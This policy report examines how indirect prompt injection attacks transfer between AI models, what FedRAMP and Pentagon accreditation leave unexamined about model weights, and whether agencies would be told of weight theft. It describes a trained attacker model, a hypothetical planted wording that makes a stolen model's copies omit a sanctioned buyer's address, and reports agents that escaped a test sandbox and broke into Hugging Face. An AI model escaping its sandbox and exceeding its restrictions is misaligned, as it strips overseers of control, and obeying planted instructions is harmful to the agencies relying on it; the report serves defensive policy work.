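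The public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* suggests that attacks that beat a robust model often work on weaker ones, but that the reverse is rare. The organizers reran the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

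An attack that gets past the best defenses is likely to get past weaker ones too, even if the models don't share a base model. A thief would therefore learn more about attacking other models from a robust model than from a weak one. If a government uses the most robust model it can find and keeps a weaker one as a backup, theft of the first could endanger both.

The contest probably overstates how well attacks transfer between models, because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. They also knew much more about each simulated office than an outsider normally would. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is based on only 44 attacks. Even so, small variations on one template worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

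An attacker that learns to mislead one model can also mislead others, even when a particular document that works on the first model fails on the rest. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write planted instructions that misled OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. They then used it, without further training, against six other models in simulated agent tasks. Given ten tries at each task, it succeeded on 22% of tasks with Gemini 3.6 Flash, 47% with GPT-6-Luna and 95% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Before its training, it had almost never succeeded against any of them.

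The researchers sent their requests through the companies' ordinary services, so they didn't need stolen weights. A thief could train a similar attacker on a stolen copy of one model, out of the developer's sight, and then use the attacker against agencies that had bought a different model.

### How much a second vendor protects

Suppose half of a government's agencies run one vendor's model and half run another's, and someone steals the first model. Let t be the chance that an attack built on the stolen model also works on the second one. If the attack works on every agency with the stolen model, the expected share of agencies exposed to it is (1 + t) / 2.

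| Chance that the attack carries over (t) | Agencies exposed | Agencies the second vendor protects |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, about the most that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 allowed | 51% | 49% |
| 44%, the lowest rate for attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 28% |
| 81%, the highest rate for those attacks | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The tests used different models and kinds of attack, so nobody can choose one of these rows with confidence. Depending on the row, a second vendor may protect almost half of the government or only about a tenth.

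A low success rate on a single try is also of limited reassurance to an office that reads many documents. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash on 6.6% of single tries but on 21.8% of tasks within ten tries. If each try had an independent 6.6% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on about half of the tasks within ten tries. Some tasks were therefore much harder to attack than others, even after repeated tries. An agency would want to know which of its own tasks are easy to attack.

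### Buying different lineages

Models from different vendors can share a lineage, which a vendor count would miss. One company may build on another's open-weight model, or train its own model on the answers of another company's model. US agencies have accused six Chinese firms of training on the answers of American models. A government that bought one of those firms' models as an alternative to Claude might therefore get a model trained on Claude's answers.

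Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists what two AI systems can have in common, including their training data, model lineage, safety training and surrounding software. A different vendor will have its own training methods and may use a different lineage, but the training data usually still overlaps. Ghanem writes about software development, where one AI system may write code and another may test it. His claim that systems with shared origins fail together in all of these roles is still a hypothesis, but his list of shared parts applies equally to two office assistants.

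He also argues that independence belongs to a pair of systems and that people should measure it instead of inferring it from who made them. His ratio, adapted to two models that read the same documents, would be

ρ = P(both misled) / [P(first misled) × P(second misled)].

Suppose each model is misled by 10% of a set of test documents. If their failures were independent, 1% of the documents would mislead both. If 4% do, ρ is 4, and a payment system that relies on the two models to check each other would be fooled four times as often as its designers assumed. Ordinary software that checks a bank account against an approved list would be a more independent safeguard, because it doesn't read the document's instructions.

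Before choosing a second model, an agency could ask each vendor which base model it used, which other models' answers it trained on, and where it got its training data and safety examples. Vendors may refuse to answer, and their answers wouldn't reveal every shared weakness, so the agency should also test whether attacks that work on its first model work on the second, and vice versa. Attacks can transfer much better in one direction than in the other.

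A government choosing a second model should consider robustness as well as lineage. A weak model with an unrelated history may be vulnerable to the same attacks as the first simply because it is vulnerable to most attacks. The best second model would be both robust and different from the first, but with only a handful of frontier developers, a government may have to trade one quality against the other.

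The US government already has some of the attacks it would need for such tests. The contest's organizers gave their full data to CAISI and its British counterpart. CAISI could try those attacks on any pair of models an agency was considering. It would also need new attacks, because the organizers gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and the developers may have trained later versions to resist them.

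## Whether cloud accreditation examines the model itself

Before putting sensitive data in a cloud service, US civilian agencies look for approval from FedRAMP, the government's program for assessing cloud security, and the Pentagon adds its own requirements. These approvals are probably the main security evidence many offices have about an AI product. They are good evidence of how well the service protects an agency's data, but much weaker evidence of how easily a planted document could mislead the model or how well the developer guards its other copies of the weights.

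### FedRAMP step by step

A cloud service goes through five steps:

1. The provider chooses a security level that suits the data its service will handle. The levels were Low, Moderate and High until June 2026, when FedRAMP renamed them Classes B, C and D. It also added a Class A for providers that plan to reach a higher class later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary.
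2. The provider draws the authorization boundary around the systems that the assessment will cover. For a chatbot, these would include the servers that run the model, the stored conversations and the login system.
3. The provider puts controls in place inside the boundary. A control is a safeguard from a catalog that NIST maintains. One control limits employees to the access their jobs require, for example, and another protects stored files.
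4. An independent assessor tests the service against every FedRAMP rule that applies to it. If FedRAMP accepts the results, it certifies the service.
5. The provider keeps looking for flaws, fixes them and reports on its progress. Under the 2026 rules it gives notice of significant changes, where it previously had to request approval, as FedRAMP explains.

FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization" because each agency also issues its own Authorization to Operate before using a service. Agencies can reuse the assessor's findings, so the provider doesn't need a full assessment for each customer.

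Providers can take one of two routes. The older one, Rev5, usually requires an agency sponsor. The newer one, 20x, relies more on evidence that software can check. In August 2025, the GSA credited this approach with cutting the process from months to a few weeks. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot. Applications for Classes B and C opened on August 31, but the pilot for Class D, the former High level, had not yet started. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027.

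### The priority lane for chatbots

AI chatbots got special treatment on the 20x route. In August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers (the CIO Council) urgently asked FedRAMP to give them priority, and FedRAMP agreed within a week. To qualify, according to FedRAMP (2025), a service had to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on and different access rights for different roles
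- keep customers' data separate, and not let anything a model learned from that data leave the customer's environment without permission
- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have the CIO Council's recommendation
- be available through the GSA's main purchasing schedule
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, and OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorization by early November 2025.

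Only the data criterion mentions models, and it is meant to protect what a model learns from an agency's files. A chatbot could meet all five criteria even if it followed every planted instruction it processed, or if a foreign intelligence service already had its weights. The criteria only determine which services are assessed first, so they shouldn't be expected to provide a full security test. But the assessment that follows also examines a cloud service rather than the model itself.

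### What each Impact Level adds

The Pentagon builds on FedRAMP with its Impact Levels. The four levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) merged levels 1 and 3 into the levels above them, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. The table summarizes the requirements in DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025).

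| Level | Information | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified, with little need for secrecy | FedRAMP Moderate. Users connect through the provider's ordinary internet link. |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified | Traffic passes through a Pentagon access point. Administrators must be US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons", and the data must stay under US jurisdiction. |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High for national security systems. The list of extra controls for the contract grows from 9 to 13. |
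| 6 | Classified up to secret | Only a cloud reserved for the Pentagon or the federal government, either isolated or connected to secret networks. |

DISA gives a qualifying service a provisional authorization, and the official responsible for each military system then decides whether to use the service there. *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), from Knox Systems, which sells help with these approvals, reports that DISA updated its requirements in December 2025 but describes the same four levels.

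At every level, the Pentagon is supposed to be able to encrypt its stored data with keys that only it controls, which would make the data much harder for a dishonest employee of the cloud company to read. The Pentagon can't protect a shared model's weights this way, because the developer needs working copies for its other customers.

### How a new model inherits an approval

Anthropic tells public-sector customers that FedRAMP and the Impact Levels certify cloud services, and that "AI models are software components" of those services. Claude for Government keeps its traffic off Anthropic's commercial servers, so each new model inherits the approval of the Google cloud that hosts it, without a separate audit.

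This makes sense for protecting agency data. When an agency moves from one Claude model to the next, its files stay in the same storage, behind the same logins, and travel over the same connections. The new weights don't give Anthropic or Google any more access to those files. Repeating the audit would mostly mean rechecking the same security controls while the agency kept using an older model that might be easier to mislead.

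But the new model can still change the agency's risk. It may be worse than the old one at resisting planted instructions, at least in some kinds of document. It may also be better at using other software, and so able to carry out a planted instruction that the old model would have bungled. An infrastructure audit doesn't measure either difference.

An agency that wants to test a new model before users get it may be able to delay it. Anthropic invites agencies whose policies require advance notice or an opt-in to discuss how to set this up. Otherwise, the model appears in the users' menu.

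### The weakest copy

A thief can take whichever copy of a model's weights is easiest to steal, and the government's copy is only one of many. Anthropic's FAQ lists six settings in which customers can run Claude: Anthropic's own service, the ordinary versions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, those two companies' government clouds, and Amazon's secret region. These settings may not all offer the same models, but a popular model's weights are probably stored in several of them. Researchers also need copies.

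If copy i has a yearly chance pᵢ of being stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of theft is 0.2% for the copy in the government cloud, 2% for the one on the developer's commercial servers, 3% for the one on its research cluster and 2% for the one in a partner's cloud. P is then about 7.0%. If the government made its own copy impossible to steal, P would fall only to 6.8%. Halving the risk at the research cluster would lower P to 5.6%.

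A hypothetical federal office reviews applications to export sensitive machine parts and uses an AI model to summarize each one. The model runs in a certified government cloud and has the same weights as the public version.

Suppose a foreign spy pays an engineer at the developer to copy the model's weights from a research cluster. The government cloud's login records would still look normal, and the hash of its model file wouldn't change. An independent assessor who later checked the government service could correctly report that its controls work.

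Meanwhile, the spy's colleagues try thousands of wordings on the stolen copy. They find one that makes the model leave the buyer's address, which a sanctioned company also uses, out of its summary. In June, a front company submits an application with that wording. The summary looks ordinary, and a busy official approves the export.

The certification was accurate throughout. The controls may have limited the damage, because the office didn't let the model approve exports by itself and kept logs that could help investigators find similar applications later. But protecting the government's copy didn't stop the theft or make the planted wording less effective.

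### Whether weight storage falls within FedRAMP's scope

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the current rule on what an assessment must cover, requires providers to include everything "likely to handle federal customer data or likely to impact" that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rule doesn't mention model weights, so whether it covers them depends on where they are and what an intruder might do.

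The copy of the model that answers an agency's questions handles federal data, so it is clearly in scope. The system that prepares the weights and sends them to the government cloud is probably in scope too, because an intruder there could alter the model before delivery and thereby corrupt the agency's work.

A research cluster that holds an identical copy of the model but supplies nothing to the government is a harder case. It doesn't handle federal data, so it would be in scope only if it were "likely to impact" that data. An earlier version of the rule, FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Standard*, defined "likely" as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context". This definition doesn't specify which probability matters. Suppose the cluster has a 3% yearly chance of theft, and a thief would have a one-in-three chance of using the weights to affect federal data. The chance of harm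 is then 1% a year, which few people would call likely. But if the test is whether harm would be likely after a theft, the relevant figure is one in three, and the cluster could reasonably be considered in scope.

The rule's history doesn't settle whether it covers a research cluster. A 2025 FedRAMP draft covered services that "directly impact" federal information and named development environments among the systems a provider might leave out. The current rule drops "directly", which makes a research cluster easier to include, but its stated purpose is to help providers draw boundaries narrowly enough to avoid unnecessary review.

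The provider also makes the first decision about what is in scope. The assessment firm Schellman describes the 2026 rules as "handing scoping authority" to the cloud provider. A provider has good reason to leave out a research cluster, because including it would subject researchers who want to work quickly to hundreds of rules. Assessments will therefore probably cover the government's copy of the model and the route by which it arrives, but not the developer's other copies.

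Partners' clouds are even easier to leave out. Providers must document the outside resources that the government service uses and any measures that reduce the risk to federal data. That doesn't include a partner that serves the same model to the public if the government service doesn't rely on it. The rule also excludes software that a provider delivers for an agency's own systems but doesn't help operate. Weights that a developer installs on a government computer, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos, may therefore fall outside FedRAMP altogether.

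### What agencies can add themselves

Supporters of the present system can argue that it already accounts for these risks. The scope rule has no exception for AI, so an assessor who thinks weight storage is likely to affect federal data can challenge a provider that omits it. A provider may also describe other systems in a supplement to its certification documents, although FedRAMP doesn't certify the supplement's contents. A developer could use the supplement to reassure agencies by explaining how it protects its weights everywhere.

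FedRAMP was never meant to be the only check. According to its 2025 draft, an agency's own authorization boundary can be wider than FedRAMP's. The Pentagon ran its own tests before approving new Claude models. DISA also lets military customers write any control from NIST's catalog into their contracts, so a customer could in principle demand penetration tests of a developer's research cluster.

Leaving the checks to each agency works well for model behavior, because any agency with capable testers can feed planted documents to its own assistant. It works less well for weight theft, because an agency can't inspect a developer's other data centers without the developer's agreement, and a small office has little bargaining power. If each agency did negotiate its own inspection, the developer would face dozens of overlapping ones, the problem FedRAMP was created to solve. A single assessment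 of weight security that every agency could reuse would be more practical.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

The closest thing to a set of controls for AI models is a group of overlays that NIST is developing. An overlay adapts the general catalog of controls to one kind of system, for instance by adding a control or explaining how to apply one. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists model weights among the components that the overlays will address. In October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" in the project's name with "super intelligence" because a presidential order required the new term.

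NIST (2026) has outlined separate volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, developers and agents. The developers' volume matters most for the theft of model weights, because it could apply wherever a developer keeps them. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, this volume will draw on earlier guidance about which parts of a model are critical for security and how to protect them.

So far NIST has published examples only for predictive AI, such as software that scores job applicants. The examples include controls to stop data from leaving a system without permission, test for weaknesses and restrict inputs to trusted sources. Restricting inputs would be difficult for an office that has to read letters from the public.

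The overlays are behind schedule. NIST planned to publish the first draft volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. When NIST updated the project's page on October 20, the newest text on it was still the January outline. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI systems that focuses on agents, and it is taking comments until December 18. The overlays are based partly on an earlier edition of this classification.

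Even the finished overlays will be guidelines. They would bind a developer only if FedRAMP, an agency or a contract required them.

### Government tests before release

The federal government also tests some models before release, but mainly to measure their capabilities. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a classified process to assess models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement.

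The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework in August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House didn't disclose the framework's text, measurements or start date. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. The Federation proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centers, following the FedRAMP model.

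A model can be good at hacking and still follow planted instructions. CAISI has tested Chinese and American models for resistance to such instructions, so the government has the skills to do so. Its latest proposal, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, meaning how much a model helps a person carry out a task. None of these tests checks how the developer stores the model's weights.

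A voluntary agreement of September 29 could lead to broader audits. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA agreed that developers of frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The controls that Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* concern dangerous capabilities, alignment, and models that break into other systems. An external auditor could also examine weight security, but the agreement does not legally require this.

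### A Pentagon rule that names model weights

The Impact Levels apply to the clouds that host the Pentagon's data, so they don't govern a developer's commercial servers. Congress has ordered a security framework that might govern them. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write the framework for the AI it acquires and then make contractors follow it. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), explicitly covers theft and model weights, and it applies to companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

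It is unclear whether the law's requirements would apply to the public copy of a shared model. The law covers the weights of any system that the Pentagon acquires, and if the public model has identical weights, protecting only the Pentagon's copy would make little sense. But the law also calls for narrowly tailored requirements and requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. A vendor could cite both provisions to argue that the rules should cover only the copy it delivered. For a further-trained model such as Claude Gov, the vendor and the Pentagon could also disagree about whether the public base model counts as one of its components.

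Congress required a progress report on the framework by June 16, 2026, but set no deadline for the framework itself. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity program for contractors, which the framework must build on, took years to finalize after a provision in the law for fiscal year 2020. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the new framework.

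Section 1512 required a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI, to be submitted to Congress by August 31, 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Section 1533 requires that a framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements, be in place by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). That framework could cover resistance to planted instructions, which an infrastructure audit leaves out.

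A strong Pentagon rule on weight storage would also help civilian agencies, even though it wouldn't apply to them. If they run the same weights as the military, any protection the Pentagon secures for every copy also protects the model they use.

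## Whether agencies would be told of a theft

An agency can restrict or replace a stolen model only if someone tells it about the theft. Most American reporting rules are meant to protect data or people, and a thief who copies a model's weights may not harm either at first.

Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights from its developer's commercial cluster, and several agencies run the same weights in a government cloud. The intruder touches no customer data, nobody suffers physical harm, and the developer discovers the theft a month later. No American rule clearly requires the developer to tell those agencies. European Union law imposes the clearest duty to report, but the developer would report to officials in Brussels rather than to the agencies.

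| Rule | What triggers a report | Who gets it | Deadline | Does this theft qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Weight theft that causes death or injury | State officials | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | No |
| Pentagon contractor rule (DFARS 252.204-7012) | An incident affecting protected defense information or systems that hold it | The Pentagon | 72 hours | Probably not |
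| FedRAMP's incident procedure | An incident affecting the certified service or its data | FedRAMP, CISA and affected agencies | 1 hour | Probably not |
| GSA's AI clause, March draft | Any confirmed or suspected security incident | The contracting officer and CISA | 72 hours | Yes, if read literally |
| GSA's AI clause, June draft | An incident affecting contractors "handling Government Data" | The contracting officer and CISA | 72 hours | Unclear |
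| CISA's planned rule for critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | CISA | 72 hours | Possibly |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including copied weights | The EU's AI Office | 5 days | Yes, for developers that signed the code |
| US securities rule | A cyber incident that matters to investors | The public | 4 business days after the company decides that it matters | Possibly |

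### State laws that wait for an injury

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Stealing a model's weights, modifying them or accessing them without authorization counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Two of the other three kinds of incident also require actual harm, and the third concerns a model that deceives its developer.

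*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. All three laws therefore leave out the theft in the example.

The condition also means that a report would come too late to serve as a warning. Suppose a spy uses stolen weights to mislead an export office, and the office approves machine parts that end up in a weapon that injures someone. The developer would have nothing to report until it learned of the injury and connected it to the theft.

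New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2025. It would also have counted a theft of weights as a reportable incident if the theft showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if no harm had happened yet. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, and the final version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Even a report to a state might not reach a federal agency. California's law allows but doesn't require officials to pass incident reports to the federal government. Arnold and Llerena criticize other state provisions that limit officials' ability to share what companies tell them about models in internal use.

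### Federal rules that follow the data

The Pentagon's contractor rule, DFARS 252.204-7012, mainly concerns covered defense information, which is sensitive unclassified information connected with a contract. A contractor must report an incident that affects this information, a system that holds it, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical. Under this rule, a contractor probably wouldn't have to report a theft from a commercial cluster that holds only the public model. The case for reporting would be stronger if a military variant were stolen, because the contract might class its weights as covered defense information.

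A companion clause for cloud services is worded more loosely, covering incidents "related to" the service the Pentagon is buying. The Pentagon could argue that the theft of identical weights is related, and the developer could answer that the Pentagon's service lost nothing and kept working. The Pentagon moved many of its cybersecurity requirements to another part of its rulebook in February 2026, but Miles & Stockbridge, a law firm, found the changes mostly nominal.

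A similar rule for contractors across the government was nearly finished in October, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). It also has a 72-hour deadline, but it applies to controlled unclassified information, which the thief in the example did not access.

FedRAMP has long required cloud providers to report an incident within one hour. But this requirement applies to the certified service, and a developer's commercial cluster is usually outside that service's boundary.

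The most promising federal rule is one that CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, has been writing under a 2022 law on critical infrastructure. CISA's 2024 proposal would make covered companies report a substantial loss of confidentiality in their systems, whether or not they held government data. Theft of a model's weights fits that description well, and the rule might cover large AI developers. In July 2026, CISA expected to issue the final rule in September, according to *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (Edwards, 2026). A company's report of a theft would allow CISA to warn the agencies that run the stolen model.

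### Reports to Brussels and to investors

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so the theft in the example wouldn't qualify under the definition alone. But a code of practice that the EU published in 2025 to help developers comply with the act classifies the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and asks for a first report within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

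The AI Office would then know that someone had stolen a model used by American agencies, but it would have no duty to tell those agencies. Arnold and Llerena point out that the act allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that have a confidentiality agreement with it. Without such an agreement, a US agency's own contract might protect it better than a report to the AI Office.

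A 2023 securities rule requires companies with publicly traded shares to disclose a cyber incident that is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The theft of a model that cost a billion dollars to train could well be material to a company that sells little else. It might not be material to Google's parent company, which has many other sources of income. Privately held developers don't have to make this disclosure.

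The disclosure would also alert the thief at the same time as the agencies. The US attorney general can delay it for national security or public safety reasons, which protects an investigation but leaves agencies uninformed unless someone tells them separately.

### The GSA's AI clause

In the United States, a draft GSA contract clause, 552.239-7001, came closest to requiring that agencies be told of a theft. The March 2026 version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required the contractor or the company that provided the AI to report "any confirmed or suspected incident" within 72 hours of its discovery, then send daily updates until the incident was over.

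The draft took its definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which covers events that unlawfully endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. Secret weights are information, and copying them destroys their confidentiality. Read literally, the definition therefore covers the theft in the example, even though the thief took no government data.

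Another paragraph of the draft supports this reading. It required companies to keep logs for at least 90 days after an incident "involving Government Data". The reporting duty was not limited to incidents of that kind, so the drafters may have meant it to cover more. A developer could object that, read literally, the duty would also cover a laptop stolen from its marketing department, which the GSA almost certainly did not intend.

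On June 17, GSA published a new draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), which removed the words "confirmed or suspected" from the reporting duty. The duty now covered incidents "affecting any contractors, including Third-party entities, handling Government Data", as quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) call the reporting requirement unchanged, which is true of the deadline, the daily updates and the logs, but not of which incidents must be reported.

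The new wording can be read two ways. Suppose a developer answers agencies' questions in one data center and trains models in another, and an intruder breaks into the second. If "handling" only describes the contractor, the developer would have to report the break-in, because it affects a contractor that handles government data. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the duty more narrowly, as covering incidents that affect the handling of government data, which would exclude this break-in. The first reading fits the grammar better, but the second better fits the clause's purpose, which is to safeguard data.

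The clause is now in use, though the GSA hasn't yet made it a permanent regulation. In the fall the GSA issued it as a class deviation, a policy that departs from the published rules until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19. Contracting officers could use it earlier and add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

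Two of the notices required by the final clause wouldn't help agencies learn of the theft. One requires contractors to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, as Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains, but a developer can have its model weights stolen without violating any rule about government data. The other gives contractors seven days to report a change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers worse, but a theft doesn't change the agency's copy of the model.

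Will reports that the final clause also narrows who has duties, binding subcontractors only if they handle government data. NVIDIA's Bruce Andrews argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This is sensible for privacy, but weights can be stolen from systems that never hold government data. If the final clause keeps the June wording on incidents, a developer could still rely on the narrow reading. An agency that wants to know about weight theft should therefore explicitly ask to be told.

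### Thirty days' notice of a new model

The clause's rules on changing models affect what happens after a theft. The March draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version, or 15 days with a minor one, before retiring the old version. The June draft required 30 days' notice before a contractor added, replaced or materially changed a model. Alston & Bird, another law firm, says the notice requirement also covered changes to data protection controls.

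Thirty days' notice gives an agency time to test an ordinary upgrade, but it is a long time to keep running a stolen model. Pullin and colleagues describe an exception in the June draft that allowed notice "as soon as practicable" for some unplanned changes and security emergencies. A developer could use an exception like this to replace a stolen model quickly. If the developer had no duty to explain the change, an unexpected update might be the agency's only sign of the theft.

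### Who learned what in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show how such news travels in practice, although neither is a known theft of weights.

Anthropic learned of the contractors' unauthorized use of Mythos Preview only from an outside tip in April, several weeks after it began. A 72-hour reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have begun with the tip, so even a strict rule would not have required a report during those weeks.

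The second was the break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model found a previously unknown flaw in their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find material that would help with the test.

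Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. The public did not learn where the attack had come from until July 21, when OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that any state law required OpenAI to disclose the breach. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the reporting category for deceptive models could apply. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. The law also requires evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard to show for a break-in that did limited damage. OpenAI's account was probably voluntary, and it left out much that outsiders wanted to know, such as how OpenAI detected the breach and how quickly it alerted those affected.

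Outsiders played a part in exposing both incidents. A weight theft might have no outside witness. The time that an agency spends exposed is the sum of three delays:

exposure = time to detect + time to report + time to respond.

If detection takes 90 days and the response takes 10, shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 3 reduces the total from 115 days to 103, or by about 10%. Halving the detection time would reduce it by 45 days. But without a duty to report, the delay in reporting has no limit, and quick detection by the developer might not help agencies at all.

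### Whether to require reports before any harm

Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should report model theft even when it has harmed nobody. Reports are meant to give officials information they lack, and officials would hear about mass casualties even if no law required developers to report them. They add that existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so reporting a wider range of incidents would add little work for developers. More demanding reports could still be required only for the worst incidents.

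Alejandro Ortega proposed a related system in 2025 for incidents that threaten national security. Frontier developers would have to notify a government agency, which would then help revise their safety and security procedures. Ortega modeled the system on those for aviation and civilian nuclear power, where companies report failures so that others can avoid them.

The industry objects mainly to duplicate reporting. The Coalition, which represents companies that sell to the government, complained that the GSA's June draft added another 72-hour report to those that the Pentagon, FedRAMP and CISA already require. It asked for one shared reporting trigger and a separate category of AI incidents, with criteria suited to the risks of language models. Theft of model weights would fit easily into that category, so its request could lead to a better rule on theft.

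False alarms are a harder problem. Suppose a developer investigates 100 suspicious data transfers a year, and one in 500 is a real theft of weights. If it reported all 100, agencies would receive a real warning about once every five years and would soon stop paying attention. If investigators could quickly dismiss all but four cases a year without missing a real theft, one warning in 20 would be real.

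A warning with a 5% chance of being right can still be worth acting on. If a week of extra precautions costs an agency $100,000 and would prevent $10 million of harm after a real theft, the precautions are worth taking whenever the chance of theft is above 1%. Agencies can therefore tolerate a fair number of false alarms if the first response is cheap.

Investigators may also want secrecy. If the thief is still inside the developer's network, a leaked warning could prompt him to erase his traces or use his attacks before agencies replace the model. The risk grows with the number of people told. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the warning, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and 87% with 200. This is a good reason to tell a few security officials first, but a weak one for telling nobody, because the thief can use the stolen copy for as long as the agencies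 remain unaware.

A duty to report a theft only once it is discovered could discourage developers from looking for one. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar worry about reports tied to risk assessments, which companies could avoid by assessing less. They propose minimum requirements for the assessments. For weight theft, the equivalent would be a minimum standard for recording who accesses the weights.

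### A contract term that would cover the theft

An agency doesn't have to wait for a new law. In plain words, a workable contract term would say:

1. The developer must warn the agency when it has good reason to think that someone has copied the weights of a model the agency uses, or of a model from which that one descends. This applies wherever the developer or its partners kept the copy, and whether or not the thief touched government data.
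2. The first warning is due within 72 hours and can be brief. It names the model and version, gives the earliest likely date of the theft, and says how confident the developer is. A fuller report follows within 30 days.
3. The developer sends the warning directly to the agency's security team and to CISA, even if the agency bought the model through a reseller.
4. The fuller report lists the government editions that share the stolen weights or descend from them. It also says whether the thief obtained any standing instructions or filters.
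5. The recipients keep the warning confidential. Only a named senior official can delay it, for a fixed period and with written reasons.
6. The developer keeps records of access to the weights for at least two years.
7. An honest warning that turns out to be wrong doesn't count against the developer. Concealing a theft is grounds for ending the contract.

The first item matters most because it removes the required link to government data, which limits most of the federal rules. Including the model's ancestors covers further-trained versions such as Claude Gov.

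The third item deals with the supply chain. The June draft tried to reach developers through resellers and other intermediaries. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out that some of these companies may have no direct contract with the government. A reseller can't report a theft that the developer hasn't told it about.

The two years of records are a response to SolarWinds, where intruders were active for about 22 months before anyone outside noticed. The GSA drafts required that records be kept for 90 days after an incident. If a developer discovered a theft in the fourth month, the records that could show what the thief took might already be gone.

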